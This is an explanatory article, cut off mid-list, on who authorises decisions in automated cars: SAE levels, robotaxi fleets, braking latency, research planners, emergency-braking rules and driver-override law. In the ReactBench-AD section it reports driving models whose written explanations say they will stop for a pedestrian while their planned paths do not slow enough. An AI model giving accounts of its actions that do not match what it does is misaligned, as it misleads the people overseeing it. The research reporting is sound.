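# Self-driving decisions made in milliseconds and meaningful human authorisation for passenger safety

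## Who and what decides in an automated car

An automated car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving, such as keeping to the lane, keeping a distance from other vehicles, braking for a pedestrian and choosing when to overtake. Carmakers have sold partial versions for years as driver assistance. These systems steer, brake or accelerate, but a human must keep supervising and is still legally the driver. A few companies now also run taxis with nobody in the driving seat. These taxis use an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, without a person watching the road.

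In both kinds of car, the software makes some decisions faster than any person can respond, so nobody can approve each one as it happens. People still authorise these cars to act, but at other times and in other ways. A regulator, an engineer, a passenger and a driver may each have approved something before the car brakes, and it is not obvious which of those approvals covers the braking.

### The driving task and its boundaries

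Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which first published its classification of driving automation in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its central term is the "dynamic driving task", the work of operating a vehicle in traffic in real time. The 2018 edition divides this task into steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

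Advanced cruise control steers, accelerates and brakes, but it cannot respond to everything on the road, so a person has to. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint proposal for new British law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission treat this missing ability to detect and respond as what separates assistance from automated driving.

Even a system that performs the whole driving task does so only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive. The domain might be limited to one town, to motorways, to daylight, or to speeds below 60 km/h when it is not snowing. If snow starts in that last case, the system usually has to hand over to a person or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state that lowers the chance of a crash.

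### The six levels, by what the person must do

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels numbered 0 to 5. The levels are more useful for describing the role of whoever is in the car than as a ranking of how clever the car is, which is how people often read them.

| Level | What the technology does | What the person in the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though emergency braking may cut in for a moment | Drive |
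| 1 | Steers or manages speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and manages speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its design domain | Stay ready to take over on request, or when the vehicle has plainly failed |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within its domain and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | Nothing, as far as safety goes |
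| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled driver could drive | Nothing |

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep looking at the road. It was available on many Ford models for about $50 a month when TimesLIVE published *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Tesla's "full self-driving" on privately owned cars is also Level 2, despite its name.

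China offers the clearest current example of Level 3. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved two electric saloons for public roads, including BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S. On designated roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h, the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals and look away. They may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt; if the car detects any of this, it issues a take-over request. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, drivers may divert their attention only "briefly", which is stricter than SAE International's rule that they need not monitor the road at all. Elsewhere Level 3 is mostly still planned. Ford and General Motors are both aiming for 2028. Volkswagen has a permit to test in the Chinese city of Hefei, but the permit does not let it sell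 such cars, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

Robotaxis are Level 4. On 2 December 2026, Hyundai-backed Motional began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas through the Uber app, in driverless electric Hyundais. No company yet offers a Level 5 car.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 causes the most confusion. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* defines a Level 3 trip as one on which you will need to drive, if prompted, to maintain safety. On a Level 4 trip, you will need to drive, if prompted, only to reach your destination. Ignoring the prompt can therefore cause a crash at Level 3, while at Level 4 it leaves you parked somewhere other than your destination.

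Manufacturers assign the levels based on what the designers intended, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify a level. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still classed as the person ready to take over. Arguments about human oversight therefore can't treat a level as evidence that a person can do the job the design gives them. The Law Commissions declined to tie their proposed legal test to a level for related reasons. They would let a car count as "self-driving" only once an authority is satisfied that it drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it.

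### How many of these cars there are

The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China for 2025, more than double the year before, The Korea Herald reported in June 2026. The total is almost certainly higher now. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide on 30 September and planned to have 3,500 by the end of the year. Together, the two fleets have about 7,250 cars. That figure excludes the cars of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter of the year (Baidu, 2026).

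Driverless rides have become fairly ordinary in some places. Waymo completed 1,528,823 of them in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The company reportedly aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

Supervised driving is harder to count, because it comes as an option on ordinary cars and matters only while the driver has it switched on. It is also still spreading. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to start an early-access programme in selected California cities in December 2026 for a system that assists from one address to another. The December instalment of Walford's round-up cites an actuarial study projecting that highly automated vehicles will remain a small share of privately owned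 cars for the next decade. If that is right, most people who own an automated car will face the problem while supervising from the driving seat.

### Minutes, seconds, milliseconds

Suppose a passenger books a car across town. Somebody or something has minutes to pick the route. On the way, a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car either waits or pulls out around it, which takes a few seconds to judge and carry out. Then a child steps from behind the van, and the steering and brakes have to act within a fraction of a second.

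SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort, terms it borrows from the psychologist John Michon. Strategic effort is trip planning. Tactical effort covers changing lanes, overtaking and choosing a speed. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions, the tiny corrections that keep a car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle. Human drivers make these corrections before they can consciously think about them. With automation, the driving system makes them instead of a person in the car.

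The driving task excludes choosing the route because users have traditionally done that themselves. In a robotaxi, the passenger names the destination, but the company's software usually chooses the route.

A fault on one timescale can call for a remedy on another. In autumn 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. The cars went to the wrong place, a fault that developed over seconds rather than milliseconds. The remedy restricted their routes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips in other states too.

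### The people involved

In a Level 1 or 2 car, the supervising driver must watch the road and correct the system. At Level 3, the driver becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over on request. The Law Commissions proposed the name "user-in-charge" for someone in the driving seat of a car that is lawfully driving itself. The user-in-charge would no longer be responsible for driving, but would still have to make sure that the car is insured and that children wear seat belts.

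A passenger in a robotaxi has neither job. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He saw the signs and lights and had time to tell her he thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He could not drive the car out because he was a passenger, not because he lacked time.

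Remote staff may advise the system or answer its queries without steering, and the fleet operator checks each vehicle and sends it out. "The manufacturer" is often several firms. Hyundai and Motional developed the Las Vegas taxi together, Uber supplies the customers, and the testing company TÜV SÜD carried out an independent audit. The British proposal deals with this by requiring one named entity to submit a vehicle for authorisation and take on the duties that follow, whether that entity builds the car, writes the software or does both.

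Regulators decide whether and where the system may drive, and they can later change those decisions. The system's driving also affects people outside the car. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" partly because construction workers were present in the zones that the cars kept entering. Those workers had not accepted any terms of use, and nor have pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. Any account of authorisation that covers only the people in the car leaves them out.

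### Four moments at which a human could say yes

The earliest of the four points is approval of the system. A company decides that its software is ready, and in many places a public authority has to agree before the car may carry anyone. The United Nations rules of June 2026 are one attempt to make those approvals uniform across countries. A single approval covers every later trip and every use of the brakes, in situations that nobody has listed. Of the four, it is also the only point at which someone can act for people outside the car before it sets off.

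The rider then decides whether to accept the ride. In Las Vegas, riders opt in through the app's settings and can decline a driverless car and ask for a human driver. Baidu (2026) announced in August that riders in Dubai can select "Autonomous", but that Uber may also match them with a driverless car when they book an ordinary category of ride. Riders matched this way consent less clearly than those who opt in. A driver who switches on BlueCruise makes a comparable choice but must keep supervising the car.

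During the drive, a person might approve or veto a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Remote staff who answer a question about a blocked road come close to this, as does a passenger with a stop control. SAE International describes cars without driving controls in which passengers could pull an emergency lever to make the system bring the car to a minimal risk condition. When a passenger decides to stop the car this way, the software still determines how and where it stops.

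Direct control, the last of these, means a person working the car with their own hands and feet. SAE International avoids the word "control" because engineers and lawyers mean different things by it. A supervising driver has direct control at all times. A Level 3 system should give up the driving when the fallback user wants it back. A Level 4 system in a car that also has a place for a driver may delay the handover, for instance until it has finished a tight bend. People inside Waymo's cars cannot override the driving system, even from the driver's seat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

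These moments do not cover all three timescales. Accepting a ride authorises the trip, and a veto can stop a manoeuvre if it comes within a few seconds. But during the drive, a person cannot authorise a particular application of the brakes before it happens. They can only approve that type of braking in advance or interrupt it once it has begun.

General schemes for human oversight of AI tend not to address decisions that must be made faster than a person can react. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose sorting decisions by risk, with software allowed to settle the trivial ones and a human making the final decision in the gravest. In a car, the gravest decisions are often the quickest, so that rule would require a human to decide when there is no time to do so. Liu and Xu recognise that autonomous systems outpace human reactions, and for cars they insist on a human choice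 that society makes beforehand, such as how to weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's.

### Authorising a decision and answering for it

Liu and Xu also treat human understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility as parts of "meaningful human control". In the sense relevant to cars, this means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that at least one person can properly answer for what it does. Both conditions are desirable, but answering for a decision happens afterwards and is a different act from authorising it, often performed by a different person.

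A supervising driver may have to answer for a swerve that the software began and she never chose. The Las Vegas passenger authorised the ride, but it would be odd to hold him answerable for how the car brakes. A company can promise to pay for every crash even if no human judged beforehand whether the car was fit for that road. An injured road worker would then be compensated but would have had no say in the risk. Lawmakers can also change who must answer for a crash without changing the car's software. Liu Fawang, an official at a centre under China's industry ministry, told China Daily (*L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*, 2026) that the driver is liable at Levels 1 and 2, whereas from Level 3 the law can divide responsibility among the driver, the carmaker and the system's supplier.

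## How the car decides within milliseconds

The driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. It reads the sensors, works out what surrounds the car, predicts where those things will go, picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. If a child steps out from behind a parked van partway through a cycle, the brakes can respond only after the sensors have captured the child and the software has processed the images. The delay between sensing an event and the brakes or steering acting on it is called latency.

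People settle a good deal of this cycle beforehand, and some of what they settle amounts to a judgement about risk.

### One cycle, from camera to brakes

Cameras supply images, radar measures distance and speed, and many cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driverless racing cars in Abu Dhabi's autonomous league carry seven cameras, four radars and three lidars. Perception software turns such readings into a description of the scene, including the positions of vehicles, people and lane edges.

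A prediction model then estimates what each road user might do next and how likely each possibility is. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes one such model from Waymo. For each road user, it outputs several possible paths, the probability of each, and a zone of likely positions that is small half a second ahead and much larger five seconds ahead.

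Planning settles what the car itself will do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, present a research system of that name from the company Hello Robotaxi and two Chinese universities. One version generates 53 candidate paths for the next four seconds. A small network estimates how well each would do on five counts, and the software picks the path with the highest score:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on drivable surface × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

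Each item is a number between 0 and 1. The collision and road-surface terms multiply everything else, so a path that probably ends in a crash scores close to zero however smooth it is. Inside the bracket, making progress on the journey counts as much as keeping a margin before a possible collision. The weights come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planners on recorded driving scenes, and people set them long before the car encountered any particular pedestrian.

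A controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DIVA, a system that issues these commands 20 times a second. Computing each one takes only 3.8 milliseconds because DIVA reuses the latest finished perception results instead of waiting for new ones. The hardware adds further delay because steering and braking can change only at a limited rate.

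DIVA also shows how engineers can shape a braking decision in advance. When a hazard appears, the car could plausibly stop or carry on. If training penalised going too far and stopping short equally, the network would learn to brake only when stopping is the more likely outcome, which tends to be late. DIVA's training therefore penalises going too far or too fast four times as heavily as stopping short, so the system commits to stopping once the probability that it should stop passes 20%, instead of 50%. Engineers chose that threshold, and nobody approves the individual stops.

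SWIFT's software encodes the current camera images in 17 to 19 ms. The version that drives in a simulator takes 109.9 ms in total to go from images to a planned path. Generating and ranking 53 candidates adds about 96 ms, and the designers left this comparison out of the simulator runs to stay within the time a real car would allow.

### Modules and end-to-end networks

Engineers can build the cycle as a chain of separate modules or as one large neural network. Student racing teams use modules, as Amaritei and colleagues describe. One program finds the coloured cones that mark the track, another builds a map from them, a third plans the car's path, and the last works out the steering and throttle. Testers can check each module separately, so they can find out whether the software detected a cone before asking whether the car steered round it. But every extra stage takes time, and a mistake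 in one stage carries over into the next.

A single end-to-end network turns sensor data into a command or a planned path, and typically learns by copying recorded driving. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, note that training can adjust perception, prediction and control together to improve the driving itself, and that these parts share computation. However, the network need not produce a list of detected objects for a person to inspect.

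Many designs fall between modular and end-to-end. SWIFT's network outputs a path, which a separate controller then follows. DIVA uses a learned controller, but its designers kept an explicit, human-readable route and target speed between planning and control. Anyone who has to approve a car before it drives can examine a modular system part by part, but mostly has to judge an end-to-end system by its overall behaviour.

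### A slow model beside a fast one

Large models that learn from video predict how a traffic scene will unfold well, but they are slow. Comparable systems that run such a model for every decision take roughly 340 to 790 ms per decision on NAVSIM, and traffic keeps moving during that time.

SWIFT splits the work between two processors. One runs a video model with two billion parameters, which updates its summary of the scene once a second and takes 941.5 ms for each update. The other runs a much smaller network, which combines fresh camera images with the most recent finished summary and produces a path about every 110 ms without waiting for the large model. The summary is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old whenever the smaller network uses it, so the designers trained the large model to anticipate the following two seconds.

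SWIFT relies heavily on the fresh images in emergencies. In simulated emergency-braking scenarios, it succeeded 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues blocked these images and left only the older summary and data such as the car's own speed, success fell to 62%.

In a car like this, therefore, even the larger model cannot review a particular braking command before it is sent. It can only shape the context in which the smaller network acts. Adding a model that reasons more carefully does not by itself mean that any reasoning takes place between the child appearing and the car braking.

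### What a delay costs in metres

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, its brakes can slow it at a constant rate a, and its latency is L. For the first L seconds nothing changes, and the car covers a distance of vL. It then takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

d = v²/(2a) + vL

Weng and Yun use the same formula. A common estimate of the hardest a passenger car can brake on a dry road is 8 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 25 m while braking, whether a person or a computer is driving. The rest of the stopping distance depends on the delay before braking starts. The table shows what happens if an obstacle is 30 m ahead when that delay begins.

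| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Result with an obstacle 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 27 m | Stops 3 m short |
| 0.25 s | 5 m | 30 m | Stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 0.65 s | 13 m | 38 m | Hits it at about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 1 s | 20 m | 45 m | Hits it at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |

The last figure comes from the 10 m the slower car has left to brake after using up 20 m. Braking over a distance s with deceleration a reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so at impact v² = 400 − 2 × 8 × 10 = 240, and v is about 15.5 m/s. The car still has 60% of its original kinetic energy when it hits.

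The formula slightly underestimates everyone's stopping distance because it assumes that full braking force arrives at once. Any lag in the brakes has to be included in L, and a wet road would lower a. Delay also makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at town speeds. At 10 m/s, braking takes only about 6 m, while a one-second delay still adds 10 m.

### Simulated driving with added delay

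The formula covers a single stop, but driving is a long series of corrections, each based on slightly old information. Two recent experiments tested how delay affects the whole series.

Weng and Yun tested a single-camera, end-to-end driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car drove four routes in two towns at three levels of traffic, which made 12 runs for each setting. They added a delay by keeping the previous command in force for a set time before the new one took effect. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car finished at least 92% of its runs and had a collision in at most 25%. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and performance collapsed between 150 and 200 ms. At 200 ms, the car finished between 0 and 8% of its runs and crashed in 83 to 100%.

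For delays of 100 ms and above, the researchers also lengthened the interval between decisions to match the delay. At 200 ms, the car decided only five times a second. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of stale information from the effect of infrequent decisions.

The same experiments show why engineers accept some delay. Smaller images take less time to process, but they make small objects such as traffic lights harder to detect. The car ran 42 red lights over its 12 runs with reduced images and a 50 ms delay, compared with 14 with full-size images and a 100 ms delay. A version that switched to full-size images only near traffic lights ran 15 and had no collisions, although the researchers told it when a light was near.

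The SWIFT paper reports a similar test on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA driving scenarios. Bench2Drive normally pauses the simulation while the software computes each decision, which hides the effect of delays on driving. In this test, traffic kept moving while the software computed. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes driven successfully |
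|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

A delay of 100 ms, close to SWIFT's own latency, had a fairly small effect on driving. A delay of one second, about as long as the car would wait if it used the large model every time, made driving nearly impossible.

These results come from research models in a simulator, and one of the two models fails on more than 40% of routes even with no delay. They don't establish the latency at which a commercial robotaxi would become unsafe, and 150 ms is not a general limit. SWIFT completed some routes with a delay of half a second, and people routinely drive with longer delays. Anticipation probably explains why they can tolerate these delays. SWIFT plans four seconds ahead, while Weng and Yun's network produces only the next command, and experienced drivers often slow down before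 a hazard develops.

### How fast attentive people respond

Drivers typically take around 600 to 700 ms to react, according to research that Amaritei and colleagues cite. Pressing a button when a signal appears is quicker, taking about 330 ms for elite racing drivers and 370 ms for other people. Someone who was not watching the road needs several seconds to take over. The student racing car from Amaritei's university needed 277 ms from sensing to acting.

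On these figures the machines react comfortably faster than people, but the comparison is loose, as Amaritei and colleagues concede. The racing car was detecting cones on a closed track. A laboratory reaction test measures a simple response to a simple signal, whereas a driver who half expects a car to pull out may already have a foot over the brake.

A more basic difficulty is that real traffic rarely has a clear moment from which to time a reaction. In a laboratory, timing can start when a light comes on, but on the road a car in the next lane may drift gradually before it is plainly cutting in. The same attentive driver will seem slow if timing starts at the first drift and very fast if it starts once the cut-in is obvious.

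In 2022 Johan Engström and colleagues proposed timing responses by surprise instead. On their account, a driver has expectations about what others will do, revises them as evidence comes in, and responds as a result of that revision. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues set out ways to measure the surprise. The simplest is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction model assigned to what then happened. An event with a probability of one in two scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10.

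Four such measures were tested on two recorded incidents, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn. The surprise signal should peak at the dangerous movement, but in one measure the peak began earlier when the new situation was compared with older expectations. The starting point therefore still depends on a setting the analyst chooses. The method is an improvement because it makes this choice explicit and applies it consistently, but it does not find a true starting time.

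Waymo uses this work to set a human benchmark for its cars. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the company's software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The tests cover emergencies that someone else starts, such as another driver running a red light. Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as the model across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario.

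No such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model also has an advantage that no person has: the testers work out what would happen if it braked, swerved left or swerved right, and keep whichever result is best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it took the place of the driver who had to respond. That makes it a demanding standard, and a more useful one than an average reaction time. It is still a standard that the company chose for itself, and one that includes expert judgement in places. (Regulators have a related idea, the "competent and careful" driver.)

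### Whether a fast system makes the right decision

A quick command is only useful if it is the right one. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested this by editing real driving scenes. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the path the recorded car had driven, at the point it would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The object appeared consistently in every camera view and in the preceding frames, and only the object and its shadow were added to the images. Any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes therefore came from the object.

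They gave 4,273 such scenes, at speeds of 5 to 40 km/h, to six openly released research models. Four were vision-language-action models, which adapt an image-and-text model to output driving paths. The other two were world-action models, which adapt a video generator.

Most planned paths went into the obstacle. The best result came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, where 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Another model, AutoVLA, often barely responded, and when a pedestrian was crossing, more than a third of its plans moved by less than 5 cm on average.

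Lack of time does not explain this. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian two seconds ahead is about 22 m away, and the car needs less than 8 m to stop once the driver brakes. A driver who did nothing for a full second would still stop in time. Some of the half-second cases were physically unavoidable, but excluding the unavoidable ones hardly changed the results.

The two Alpamayo models generate a short written explanation before each path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping, but the path that followed usually did not slow the car enough. Failure to detect the pedestrian therefore does not explain the problem either. Even when the researchers supplied an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models still collided in most of the scenes. A person reading the explanations to check on the car would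 have been wrongly reassured.

Part of the problem seems to be training on ordinary driving, in which hard braking is rare. The researchers compared successive training stages of a model called ReCogDrive at speeds below 20 km/h. Its benchmark score for normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8 over these stages, while the improvement in safety from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from about 10 percentage points to 3.

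Theodoridis and colleagues reduced this weakness fairly easily by taking a partly trained version of ReCogDrive and training it briefly on extra examples: a third with an object in the way and a target path that braked for it, a third with a harmless object off to the side, and a third unedited. Across all the test scenes, making the object visible raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before the extra training and by 41.4 points after it, with almost no loss in normal driving performance. The model also braked for animals, which the extra examples did not include. In unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, where the researchers changed only the speed they gave the model, safe plans rose from 7% to 54%, so nearly half were still unsafe.

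The test is limited because it scores one plan at one moment, while a car on the road would plan again a fraction of a second later and might brake then. The inserted objects also do not look perfectly real, and these models are not the software in a commercial robotaxi. Still, the result shows that responding within a tenth of a second and scoring well on standard benchmarks does not guarantee that a system will brake for a person in the road.

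### Automatic emergency braking

Cars that can brake without the driver's approval have been on the road for years. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make AEB standard in the United States, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles.

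The software calculates the time to collision by dividing the gap to the object ahead by the speed at which the car is closing on it. As that time shrinks, the car first warns the driver and then brakes. The threshold for braking is hard to choose. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 62 mph (100 km/h) needs about 48 m to stop at 8 m/s², so the brakes must act at least 1.7 seconds before impact. At that point, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes and in no danger. A later threshold would reduce unnecessary braking but allow some crashes that the car could have avoided.

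The driver can usually cancel the braking, typically by pressing hard on the accelerator or steering sharply. This limits the harm of a false alarm but does not prevent it. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and the driver takes 650 ms to respond, the car will already have slowed by about 19 km/h.

False braking happens. In 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open. Truckers have blamed the shadows of bridges, and guardrails on bends. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.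 These cases involve heavy trucks, which behave very differently from cars under braking, and the number of complaints does not show how often false braking occurs.

Automatic braking nonetheless has a good record in cars. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that vehicles with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as those without. Her 2022 study found a reduction of roughly a quarter in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on unlit roads at night.

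In May 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from September 2029, and set much tougher performance requirements. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* says they must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade group sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. The group's head, John Bozzella, says the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically.

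On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 date stands for now. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* notes that the agency is also inviting evidence on whether unexpected braking is a significant danger.

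So the argument in Washington is about where to set the threshold and how well the brakes must work. Hardly anyone proposes that the car should need a person's approval before braking. AEB is a narrow case because it only brakes, in an emergency, in a car that a person is otherwise driving. A driverless car needs the same ability but has nobody there to make up for a failure. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay "confounding" because the same government department is trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking to avoid crashes.

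## The case for a person who approves or stops the car during the drive

Nobody can approve each use of the brakes in advance, but much of a drive happens over seconds or minutes, which leaves time to agree to a lane change, refuse it, or tell the car to pull over. Two views hold that someone inside the car should keep this authority. On the driver-control view, a licensed driver must supervise the software and be able to override it. On the passenger-consent view, riders need no driving skill, but the company must tell them honestly what they are agreeing to and give them a working way to stop the car.

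### The duty to control a vehicle

The legal basis for the driver-control view is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that aligns traffic rules across most of Europe and many other countries. Under the convention, every moving vehicle must have a driver, and "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Its definition of a driver, reproduced on the Dutch government's law site Overheid.nl (2022), includes people who guide cattle along a road. The United States is not a party to the convention but belongs to the 1949 Geneva convention, which has a similar clause.

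Once cars began to steer themselves, lawyers disagreed about whether the person in the driving seat was still "able to control" them. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal from the carmakers' international association to settle the question. An amendment to the convention, in force since March 2016, accepts driver assistance if it meets international vehicle rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A driver could now meet the duty to control the car by being able to override its steering, even while the car steered itself.

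Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a car is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical and traffic rules. A United Nations explanatory note excludes driver assistance from this provision. A robotaxi can therefore be lawful under the treaty with nobody driving, if the country allows it. A person using driver assistance is still the car's driver and still has a driver's duties under the treaty.

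### Why keep a driver

Supporters of driver control argue that people understand a street in ways that software often does not. A driver knows that a child may follow a football into the road, and that a police officer's wave overrides a green light. When a Waymo drove through a construction zone in May 2026, its passenger read the signs and lights correctly, but the car kept going.

The same thinking underlies *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the international rules for approving cars with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. The original text, which took effect in September 2024, acknowledges that such a system cannot handle every situation and that traffic rules vary too much between countries for software to follow them all. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to cover these gaps.

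There is also a statistical argument for having two decision-makers. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100,000, so adding the driver makes the car a hundred times safer even though the driver misses ten times as many hazards as the software. But the evidence on attention suggests that drivers watch less carefully because the software rarely fails. The failures are then not independent, and much of the benefit disappears.

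Serious defenders of driver control therefore ask for more than the driver's presence. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018) lists three requirements: the driver must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the context and about whether an action is lawful, and be properly trained. The paper also notes that automation requires skill in supervising, while drivers have mostly learned to handle a vehicle. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide educational material, but its drafters concede that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it.

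The regulation is firmer about the override. Drivers must be able to switch the system off at any time. They can override its speed control by braking harder than it does, and its steering by turning the wheel. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to hold up a 5 kg weight. Manufacturers must also allow for the driver's reaction time when designing how the system behaves, including when it fails.

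Monitoring is meant to keep the driver ready to use these powers. Under the original text, a driver who looks away from the road gets a warning after 5 seconds at the latest, a stronger one within 3 more seconds, and, within another 5, an instruction to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the stronger warning. A car at 130 km/h could therefore travel for up to 18 seconds, or 650 m, before it begins to stop itself. Manufacturers can design the car to intervene sooner.

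### What a driver approves in a confirmed lane change

Regulation 171 defines a "manoeuvre" as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. The rules on confirmation apply to manoeuvres, such as lane changes and turns, and sort them by who starts them. They have never applied to most of what the software does, such as braking behind a lorry or choosing a speed for a bend.

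| Kind of manoeuvre | Who starts it | What happens if the driver does nothing | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it unprompted | No manoeuvre | The driver must ensure that it is legal |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | No manoeuvre | The system should aim not to propose an illegal one |
| System-initiated | The system announces it and begins | The manoeuvre goes ahead | The manufacturer must design the system to follow them |

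The driver remains responsible in all three cases, but the effect of not responding differs. If the driver is daydreaming, a lane change that needs confirmation won't happen, while a system-initiated one will go ahead because the driver hasn't objected.

Suppose a car with driver assistance comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway. A confirmed lane change under the original text goes roughly as follows:

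1. The system looks for a justifiable reason to change lanes, which the lorry provides. It must not propose crossing a line that cars may not cross, or knowingly force others to brake or swerve unreasonably.
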